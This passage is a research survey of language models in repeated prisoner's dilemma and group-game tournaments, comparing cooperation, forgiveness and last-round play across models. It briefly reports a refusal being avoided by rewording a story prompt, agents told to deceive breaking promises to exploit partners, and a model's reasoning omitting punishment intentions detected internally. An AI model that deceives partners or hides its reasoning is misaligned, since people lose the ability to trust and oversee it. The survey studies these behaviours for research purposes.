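| GPT-4o mini, showdown | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Gemini, showdown | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
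| Claude 3 Haiku, showdown | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |

In the longer games, all three models almost always continued mutual cooperation, but they differed in what they did after either player defected. Gemini rarely forgave or made amends, and it did both less often when the chance of the game ending after each round was 25% than when it was 10%. GPT-4o mini made amends more often at the higher chance, 56% of the time compared with 33%, even though the game was likely to end sooner.

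These rates come from real games, so they depend on the opponents as well as the model. GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of defections in the ordinary 10% tournament and 47.3% in the showdown, which had the same stopping probability. The main difference between the two was the opponents. Both models also forgave more when random players kept joining. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as adaptation to a noisy environment, although forgiving a random player gains nothing.

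The fingerprints describe particular models, and a company's next model may behave differently. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three, but when Pal and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 one past round, it never cooperated after being exploited. All the models in these tournaments are now old, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that cooperation differs between generations of models as well as between companies.

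### Why the winner depends on the field

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift finished with six copies in the first 10% tournament. When Payne and Alloui-Cros replaced only the two language models with newer ones, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift finished with two copies, and the Bayesian player took the lead with seven. Part of the difference may be luck, since they ran each tournament once, but a strategy's score always depends on its opponents.

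Knight and colleagues worked out what would have happened if up to four of 209 other strategies had also entered Axelrod's second tournament, which gave nearly 79 million possible tournaments. Tit for Tat won 85% of those with one newcomer and 75% of those with four. Knight (2025), in *A new preprint*, argues that these wins reflect how well the original field suited Tit for Tat rather than its strength, since most of its opponents were still the original entrants.

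In a mostly cooperative field, even a very lenient player does well. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament, an entry by Danny Champion cooperated in 95% of its moves and averaged 2.79 points a round, compared with 2.88 for Tit for Tat. When they flipped 1% of moves to simulate mistakes, the average cooperation rate in the field fell from 75% to 65%. The winner then cooperated only 61% of the time, while Tit for Tat cooperated 70% of the time and lost its lead.

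The same thing can happen in a tournament with language models. The table shows the average scores Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat would get in ten-round matches against Payne and Alloui-Cros's ten classic strategies. These averages hold if the Bayesian player cooperates with any player that cooperates, as it nearly always did in the showdown.

| Opponent | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|
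| Each of the six that don't defect first | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Prober | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Alternator | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Random | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average of all ten | 2.64 | 2.64 |

Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate tie. Tit for Tat does better against Alternator and Random, but it retaliates against Prober's test defection, and Prober then defects for the rest of the match. Always Cooperate doesn't retaliate, so it loses only one round. If three Always Defect players were added to the ten strategies, which don't include it, Always Cooperate would average 2.03 points and Tit for Tat 2.24.

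A model can therefore cooperate with everyone and still score well, provided that few of its opponents take advantage. But a high cooperation rate doesn't mean that a model cooperates unconditionally. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of its moves in the ordinary 10% tournament, but it retaliated after 84% of the defections against it. Its cooperation rate was high mainly because its opponents seldom defected.

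### Two other tournaments

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models against a much larger field of 240 classic strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Each pair played 20 times, and there was no copying between phases. They report that the models matched or beat the best classic strategies, with an average advantage of 12.6 wins per round.

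Singh and colleagues don't name the models, which makes the result hard to use or repeat. They also count wins, which is a different measure from Axelrod's average score, since Tit for Tat came first in his tournaments without outscoring its opponent in any match. They describe the models as nice, provocable and generous, but their table of those traits covers only classic strategies. The table also lists Suspicious Tit for Tat as never retaliating, although that strategy copies its opponent's defections.

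In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues changed the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models' cooperation rate dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. When it began to mix cooperation with defection, the rate swung up and down by about 5% before settling. They measured adaptation by how quickly a player recovered after the switch. This is a questionable measure against a constant defector, because a player scores more points by defecting for the rest of the game.

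Ten people played the same games for comparison. After a switch, they took 5.4 rounds to recover and cooperated 62% of the time, while the best model took 3.7 rounds and cooperated 67% of the time. But the paper's introduction says that people adapted faster, and its conclusion says that they cooperated more in the long run. Some of the payoffs are also impossible as averages per round. The paper reports that people facing a fixed opponent cooperated 78.5% of the time and earned 4.12 points, but the most anyone could average at that rate is 3.43. The comparison is too small and too inconsistent to show whether models or people adapt faster.

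*Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* returned to the evolutionary design with 28 agents: 12 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, 13 classic strategies and three learning algorithms. Across five phases, the tournaments varied the length of the games, the randomness of the models' answers and whether agents could track individual opponents. Most of the language models kept cooperating at high rates in games so short that theory predicts universal defection. Only GPT-5-mini adapted in a sophisticated way. GPT-4o mini's behaviour at 75% stopping was therefore more typical than Gemini's, at least among these models.

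### Do the written reasons explain the moves?

Payne and Alloui-Cros asked the models for a reason before every move, to look for signs that they were thinking about the game. Two language models then classified a 10% sample of the reasons. About 95% of Gemini's reasons referred to how long the game might last, compared with 76% of those from OpenAI's models. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, 146 of 148 sampled reasons from Gemini mentioned the game's length, compared with three of ten from GPT-4o mini. About three quarters of the reasons from Gemini, and a similar share from OpenAI's models, referred to the opponent.

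Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasons models give help produce their moves, and part of their evidence is that the two are correlated. When an opponent had just defected, the OpenAI model retaliated 76% of the time if it discussed that opponent and never if it didn't. Gemini retaliated 97% of the time with such a discussion and 85% without.

But a reason for retaliating will nearly always mention what the opponent did, so the link would look the same if the model had chosen its move first and then written a reason to fit it. The figure for OpenAI without a discussion is also based on only about 23 moves.

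The models' mistakes are better evidence that their stated reasoning influenced their moves. In the tournament where each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Gemini once miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33. It then cited the value of building cooperation and cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament. In another match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had cooperated throughout, although its opponent had just defected, and then cooperated. If the models had chosen their moves from the true facts and made up the reasons afterwards, both would more likely have defected.

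These are two striking cases out of thousands, and in each the model could have leaned towards cooperating first and made the error as a result. An experimenter could test this by correcting the error in the model's stated reason. If Gemini defected after four rounds was changed to 1.33, that would show that the reason influences the move.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* comes closer to such a test. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering played 50 games against each of five opponents with fixed strategies, with a stated 70% chance of another round. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence, asked which of the five strategies it was facing and what it would do, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. They also removed sentences one at a time and measured how much this changed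 the model's predictions for the text that followed.

The model's estimate of its opponent's strategy usually settled before its choice of move. The estimate settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against Always Defect and 88% of the way through against Tit for Tat, while the choice of move typically settled only at 98%. For all five opponents, changes in the estimate predicted later changes in the move slightly better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the estimate. This supports Payne and Alloui-Cros's view that working through the text can affect the decision. However, the question offered the model five named strategies, so it may have prompted an estimate that the model would not have formed by itself.

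The table shows how often the model identified its opponent correctly and the probability it gave to the best move, before and after reasoning.

| Opponent | Identified before | Identified after | Best move before | Best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always Defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
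| Tit for Tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's play against four opponents but made it much worse against Tit for Tat, where the best move is to cooperate. In 95% of the rounds where the model misidentified its opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier and then reasoned its way to a different answer. Its play got worse during the game, as the probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten.

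Some of these errors are understandable because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, Tit for Tat looks the same as Always Defect or Grim. Even so, with a 70% chance of another round, it is worth trying a cooperative move if it has more than a 21% chance of restoring lasting cooperation. The model lost points because it became too sure that the opponent would never cooperate. Against Random, it could misidentify the opponent and still play well, because defecting was the best move anyway.

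The written reasoning was also incomplete. The researchers used a technique that estimates, from activity in the model's middle layers, which words it is close to producing. In one game against Tit for Tat, the technique detected "exploit" 605 tokens, or word fragments, before the model wrote it. In 71% of rounds, words about punishment appeared internally but never in the text. That figure may overstate how much the model left out, because the researchers counted a word if it was among the top 20 candidates at any point in a long piece of reasoning. Outsiders can't run this analysis on Gemini or GPT-4o mini, whose internal activity isn't public, but they can edit the written reasons and see whether the moves change.

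## Populations of strategies written by models

In the tournaments described so far, the models chose every move. An experimenter can instead ask a model to write complete strategies in advance, then let the strategies compete without the model. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They wanted to know whether competition among agents built on these models would favour aggressive or cooperative agents.

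### How the method works

1. The model describes a strategy for the game in words. The prompt asks for an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral strategy, and the model writes 25 of each.
2. ChatGPT-4o turns each description into a program that reads the history of a match and returns a move. The researchers check the programs for safety and repair or replace any that have bugs.
3. The programs play matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. In the noisy version, each move has a 10% chance of flipping.
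4. A Moran process, which copies one player at a time with odds set by its payoff, runs on a population of twelve agents until all of them have the same attitude.

Each agent in the population has an attitude but no fixed strategy. Before every match, it randomly draws one of the 25 programs written for its attitude. Selection therefore acts on the typical result of asking the model for a strategy with a given attitude, such as aggressive, and a single lucky program can't take over the population.

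Willis and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. The default prompt describes the game in the language of game theory. With self-refinement, the model then lists criticisms of its strategy and rewrites it. The story prompt describes a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then adapts its plan to the game. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one of the original stories, about academics who could share or hide their findings. The refusals stopped when the researchers changed the academics to commercial engineers.

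Willis and colleagues ask models for whole strategies partly because earlier research had found that models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. A model that writes a strategy can include code to detect such patterns, and many of the strategies contain such code. Writing whole strategies also takes far fewer queries. A tournament among 75 programs has 2,775 matches and more than five million moves, and asking a model for each move would take a separate query every time.

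Users can also inspect and test a program before they rely on it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models could do this inspection. They gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against Always Cooperate. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct, and still got 84% right when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

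A model might play differently if it chose each move itself instead of writing a program to play for it, and these programs can't exchange messages. The results apply best to agents that carry out a policy written beforehand, such as an automated bidder.

### The first results

The table shows the average points per round for the strategies ChatGPT-4o wrote with the default prompt, without noise.

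| Strategy | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

The cooperative and neutral strategies usually opened by cooperating and then played much like Tit for Tat. The aggressive ones usually opened by defecting. They outscored their opponents, but both sides scored far less than 3 points.

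When the population began with four agents of each attitude and no noise, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive agents took over in 14% of 100 runs and Claude's in 4%. If payoffs made no difference, aggressive agents would have taken over in 33%. Across both models and all three prompts, they took over in at most 19% of runs.

Willis and colleagues also started populations with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind. With the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive agents then took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly the 67% expected by chance. The payoffs in the table explain why. Each agent plays eleven matches, and its average points from them add up to

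aggressive: 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.4

cooperative: 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.4.

Selection therefore favoured neither aggressive nor cooperative agents at the start. Claude's aggressive strategies earned less, so an aggressive agent earned a total of 16.6 and a cooperative one 20.2, and aggressive agents took over in only 36% of runs.

### The repetition with newer models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The number of strategies, the population size and the noise stayed the same, but each condition had 500 runs. These are the results for GPT-5.4 Mini with self-refinement:

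| Start (aggressive, cooperative, neutral) | Noise | All aggressive | All cooperative | All neutral | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | None | 4% | 70% | 26% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 4, 4, 4 | 10% | 25% | 42% | 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 8, 2, 2 | None | 28% | 46% | 26% | 67%, 17%, 17% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 10% | 60% | 19% | 20% | 67%, 17%, 17% |

In the first row, each attitude starts with a third of the places, so by chance each would take over in about 167 of the 500 runs. Aggressive agents took over in about 20 runs and cooperative agents in about 350. Chance would rarely move a result more than four percentage points from 33%, so the neutral agents' 26% is also a real shortfall. At the start of these runs, a cooperative agent averaged 2.10 points a round and an aggressive one 1.26, which made the cooperative agent 1.7 times as likely to be copied.

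When most agents were aggressive and there was no noise, a cooperative agent initially earned 42% more than an aggressive one. Aggressive agents still took over in 28% of runs, because two cooperative agents can easily die out by chance before they multiply.

The next table averages the share of aggressive endings over the four models.

| Prompt | Even start | Even start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
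|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5% | 22% | 24% | 59% |
| Story | 15% | 34% | 51% | 69% |
| Self-refinement | 19% | 31% | 51% | 65% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, aggression did worse than chance for every model and prompt. Noise removed most of that disadvantage. The payoffs that Willis and colleagues report suggest it did so mainly by lowering what cooperative strategies earned. This is simpler than their own explanation, that noise hides aggression because a player can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. With the default prompt, noise cut what Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned from each other from 2.99 points a round to 2.07, less than the 2.25 they would have averaged by tossing coins. What its aggressive strategies earned from cooperative ones barely changed, from 1.42 to 1.45. In an evenly mixed population, the cooperative agents'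 lead fell from 65% to 24%, almost entirely because they did worse with each other and with neutral agents. More forgiving strategies would have kept more of that lead. With the story prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies still earned 2.51 from each other under noise.

Self-refinement made aggression more successful in both studies. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), a short version of the first study, attributes this to the aggressive strategies cooperating more after the rewrite. It warns that self-refinement could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable, and Zúñiga Bolívar repeats the warning.

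The danger looks smaller when measured in points. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 refined its strategies, aggressive endings from an aggressive majority rose from 12% to 59%. But two of its unrefined aggressive strategies earned 1.00 point a round together, which is constant mutual defection, and two refined ones earned 2.43. If every other ending is worth about 3 points, the average payoff at the end was

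default: 0.12 × 1.00 + 0.88 × 3 = 2.76

self-refinement: 0.59 × 2.43 + 0.41 × 3 = 2.66.

The ending changed in nearly half the runs, but the average agent lost only a tenth of a point. Counting the runs that end aggressively therefore overstates the harm when the aggressive strategies have become milder.

### What a cooperative ending measures

A cooperative ending shows that the cooperative strategies earned more than the aggressive ones. It doesn't show that the model prefers to cooperate, since the model wrote both kinds of strategy because the prompts asked for them. Cooperation can win because the model is bad at writing aggressive strategies.

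Zúñiga Bolívar's Index of Differential Capabilities makes this comparison directly. It divides the average payoff of a model's aggressive strategies by that of its cooperative ones, giving equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. For GPT-5.4 Mini with self-refinement, it is

(1.07 + 1.43 + 1.25) / (1.34 + 2.85 + 2.31) = 0.58.

A value of 1 means that the two kinds did equally well. The twelve combinations of model and prompt range from 0.45 to 0.93, and the index predicts the endings well. With an even start and no noise, aggressive endings occurred in at most 5% of runs for the five combinations below 0.7, and in 12% to 27% for the other seven, all above 0.78. Most of the variation in the index comes from the aggressive strategies, whose average payoff ranged from 1.06 to 2.65 points, compared with 1.88 to 2.90 for the cooperative ones.

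GPT-5.4 Mini with the default prompt has the lowest index. Its aggressive strategies cooperated in less than 3% of their moves against any type of opponent, so they were close to Always Defect. Against opponents that retaliate, this earns little more than 1 point a round. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.05. Aggressive endings fell from 14% for ChatGPT-4o to 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini, but much of the fall could be due to the newer model writing cruder aggressive strategies rather than to progress towards cooperation.

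The 70% figure for GPT-5.4 Mini also needs careful interpretation. With the default prompt, the same model had 53% cooperative and 45% neutral endings, so aggression lost about as often as it did after self-refinement. But self-refined cooperative strategies earned only 2.31 points against neutral ones, down from 2.90. The two kinds cooperated less with each other, and cooperative agents more often replaced neutral ones.

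The neutral strategies are better evidence of a model's own inclination, because the prompt asks for no particular attitude. With the default prompt and no noise, those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Gemini models cooperated with each other in almost every round, and GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperated in 88% of their moves. Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to follow human values may have given them a cooperative bias. But a purely self-interested player would also benefit from cooperating conditionally over 1,000 rounds, and models were trained on many texts that recommend Tit for Tat. Claude's refusal to help an academic hide findings is a clearer sign of a preference, because the incentives were the same as in the engineering story that it accepted.

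The 500 runs reduce the effect of luck in the Moran process, but they can make the results look more precise than they are. All of them draw on the same 25 strategies for each attitude, and a new set might do better or worse. In the first version of the paper, two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets had only 21 and 7 strategies in total instead of 75. When Zúñiga Bolívar completed them, the most common ending with self-refinement changed from neutral to cooperative. Each company's model wrote the code for its own strategies, so differences between companies may partly reflect programming skill. *Not a Monolith* (2026) applied the same method to models from four Chinese labs and found differences between those labs too.

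### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups instead of pairs and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They asked six models for "collective" and "exploitative" strategies, 512 of each, for three group games lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the players. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the players contribute. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much.

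To model how people might choose AI agents, the researchers simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' agents played four games in random groups of either 4 or 64. The 64 highest scorers kept their strategies. The other users copied the model and attitude of someone else, with odds set by payoff, and sometimes switched at random. Each simulation stopped when one combination of model and attitude reached 75% of the population, or after 200 generations.

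In five of the six combinations of game and group size, exploitative strategies won all 100 simulations. The exception was the shared resource game in groups of four, where collective strategies won all 100. In groups of 64, the final populations achieved only 5% to 20% of the possible gain from cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies won most often, because they consistently defected and benefited from others' contributions.

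Willis and colleagues also report that when agents put their own gain first, newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones. They compared groups that each used strategies from a single model. In the public goods game, groups using Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies ended in universal defection, while groups using DeepSeek R1's did well. With the shared resource, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most agents were collective. The older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better.

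This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the models come from different companies and differ in size and in whether they reason before answering. Mistral also wrote nearly the same strategies whichever attitude the prompt requested. Its exploitative agents did less damage largely because it had barely followed the instruction to exploit.

### Why the two results differ

Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperation still tended to win with newer models, while the later group study by Willis and colleagues found that exploitation did. The models' age can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate of aggressive endings in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player repetition and also appears in a revised version of the group study, which uses "selfish" instead of "exploitative". In that version's public goods game, the model's selfish strategies made up 8% of the population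 at equilibrium in groups of four and 66% in groups of 64.

Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that the method of selection or the size of the population might explain the conflict. Group size is a more likely explanation, because changing it alone made a large difference in the later study. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 point gets back 2/n points, where n is the number of players. That is half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Retaliation also works less well in larger groups, because it hurts the whole group and each player notices it less.

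Several other differences could contribute. A Moran run includes strategies from only one model, so the aggressive ones win only if that model writes them well. In the later study, the most effective exploiter among six models can spread. Its games last 20 rounds instead of 1,000, and the programs have access to that number, so nearly all the selfish ones defect in the last round. Stronger selection also hurt cooperation. In groups of four playing the public goods game, the share of collective strategies fell from 53% to 18% when the strength of selection was raised from 0.25 to 4.

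The effect of population size is harder to assess because other conditions usually change with it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) simulates imitation among models that play in groups of six, and compares populations of 6 and 30. The smaller population is a single group, while in the larger one each agent's payoff is averaged over many groups. Increasing the population therefore changes who meets whom as well as how strategies spread. Running the later study's selection rule on the two-player strategies would help separate these causes.

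The studies also measure success differently. One records which attitude takes over, and the other also measures how well the population does. These measures can lead to different conclusions. In the revised group study, with strong selection and groups of four using the shared resource, selfish strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 87% of the population. The population still achieved 94% of the possible gain, because those strategies cooperated when it benefited them.

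### Communicating agents and hostile groups

The clearest evidence that the game matters comes from the November 2026 study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, who gave copies of one model the same neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions in both a two-player and a four-player game. In the prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents earned these points per round:

| Agent | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
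|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn more than deceptive ones against every type of opponent. Even if almost the whole population were deceptive, a few benevolent agents would earn about 1.68 points to the deceptive agents' 1.45 and would spread. The deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found little reward for deception in two-player games. Their agents wrote programs that could read each other's code, and the agents told to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents.

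Benevolent agents do slightly better than neutral ones against every opponent, so the replicator equation predicts that they take over. But they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds, and they earn 1.90 points when they play each other, compared with 2.33 for two neutral agents. The population would therefore end up poorer than if everyone had stayed neutral.

In the four-player game, deceptive agents earned more than benevolent ones. Each round, every agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up pollution so that apples kept growing for everyone. When the agents could exchange messages, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points a round, while each of the others earned 1.38. Without messages, the gap was much smaller, at 3.76 to 2.14. Deceptive agents had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested, and the benevolent agents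 cleaned more often when messages were allowed. The benevolent agents could not punish only the deceptive one, because if they had stopped cleaning, everyone would have had fewer apples.

A lone benevolent agent among three deceptive ones earned 0.79 points to their 3.32, so benevolent agents would struggle to establish themselves in a hostile population. But Tirapongprasert and colleagues applied the replicator equation only to the prisoner's dilemma, so they did not calculate how far deception would spread in the larger groups.

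## Differences between models, partners and final rounds

Researchers began testing language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in 2023, and the first results disagreed about how cooperative the models were. GPT-4 seemed unforgiving in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, where Akata, Schulz and colleagues had it play ten-round games with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times in a row. Changing the option labels, their order or the cover story made little difference.

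That program would have cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 90 points from its nine defections, while forgiving at once would have earned it 72. GPT-4 also cooperated in every round with each opponent that never defected, including a copy of itself. This is how Grim plays, and it is less selfish than a high defection rate suggests. GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

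*Nicer Than Humans* came to a more favorable conclusion, judging Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 at least as cooperative as people. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, but Llama 3 exploited any opponent that didn't always cooperate. The human figures came from earlier publications, not from people facing the same random opponents. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

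### Twenty-five models in the same games

Felipe Affonso made a much broader comparison in April 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas, such as sharing a restaurant bill. The prompt gives the number of rounds, usually ten. The software labels the options with neutral letters such as J and F. It draws a new pair for each game and shuffles their order every round, so a model can't look cooperative just because it prefers a certain letter or the first option.

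The models behaved alike in auctions and in games where both players want to coordinate, but they differed greatly in the ten cooperation games. The table gives percentages for 13 of the models.

| Model | Cooperated overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
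| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Overall cooperation rates depend on the partners as well as the models. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, played each other and a set of fixed strategies. The nine larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, once per game. Partly as a result, Opus was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time and Haiku only 50% of the time. If Haiku had met Opus's partners and responded to each move as it did in its own games, it would have cooperated in about 51% of its moves after the first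 round instead of 37%. The difference in partners could therefore explain nearly half of the gap between the two models, which Affonso links to the larger models' greater capability. Haiku caused some of that difference itself, because strategies such as Tit for Tat copied its defections.

The trends over time are more reliable among the small models, which all played against the same set of opponents. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend holds for the larger models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

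In Affonso's figures, GPT-5 Mini defects about twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, 94% of the time instead of 50%. Affonso warns that an organisation upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

The paper also calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. In the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models, but sorting 25 models into seven groups at random would account for 25% on average. Knowing the developer helps predict the rates of Anthropic's four larger models, which were within 2.5 points of each other, but helps very little with OpenAI's eight models, which ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

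### Reciprocation and forgiveness

Affonso bases the behavioural profiles on the last two columns of the table. "Strict reciprocators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, usually return cooperation and rarely forgive a defection. "Grudge-holders", such as the Gemini 3 models, return cooperation but forgive fewer than 3% of defections. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, hardly ever cooperate.

Affonso compares strict reciprocators to Tit for Tat and grudge-holders to Grim, but these rates can't distinguish the two strategies. Tit for Tat and Grim differ only after a round in which the player defected and its partner cooperated, and the rate of cooperation after a partner cooperated combines those rounds with rounds in which both cooperated. The line between the two groups is also inconsistent, because GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator although it forgives less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

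In Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B had the strangest profile because it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Yet when Pal and colleagues showed it one past round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated all 50 times. Their prompt described an open-ended two-player game, whereas Affonso's games had a known length and included group dilemmas. A model's profile in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

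### Play in the last round

Defecting always earns more points than cooperating in a known last round. The table shows the percentage of the time that some of Affonso's models cooperated as the end approached.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
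| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The 56.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 is 41 of 72 games. Its partners included strategies that always defected, and Opus rarely cooperated with those after the first round. The change between rounds 9 and 10 shows most clearly how Opus treated the ending. Its cooperation rate barely moved, while Gemini 3 Pro's dropped to zero.

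Models can differ in the last round even when their partners are cooperative. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), De Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Some partners used a generous strategy, always cooperating after the model cooperated and often after it defected. In the last round with these partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 games and GPT-5.2 in none of 90.

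GPT-5.2 can't have defected only because it expected its partner to defect. In one condition, where the partner had a cooperative reputation and showed friendly facial expressions, GPT-5.2 rated the partner's likelihood of cooperating in the last round at 88 out of 100 on average, but defected in that round in all ten games. A partner that knows which model it faces could plan for GPT-5.2's last-round defection, or exploit Claude's behaviour by cooperating for 19 rounds and defecting in the twentieth.

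In the study by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 55 of the 90 last rounds, including 26 of 30 when the partner had a good reputation and 9 of 30 when the partner had a bad one. This conflicts with Affonso's description of the Gemini 3 family as universally defecting in the last round. De Melo and colleagues presented the game as an investment choice and gave the models information about the partner's character, so the setting evidently affects how Gemini plays the last round.

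### A value or an oversight?

Affonso suggests that Claude cooperates in the last round because it values cooperation for its own sake, citing the fact that Claude still mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning in round 10. But Affonso concedes that Claude may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction.

But a player can defect in the last round without backward induction, as long as it notices that the round is the last. Affonso's prompt gives both the current round and the total. Claude models also seem to understand the payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question about the rules correctly in de Melo and colleagues' test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defects in single-round games when told to maximise its own points.

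Several explanations remain. Claude may not infer from the round number that no more rounds will follow, or it may continue a pattern that has worked for nine rounds. Its choice may also depend on something besides points. The sample prompt in Affonso's paper lists the points but has no instruction to maximise them, so a model that chooses a fair outcome isn't disobeying the prompt.

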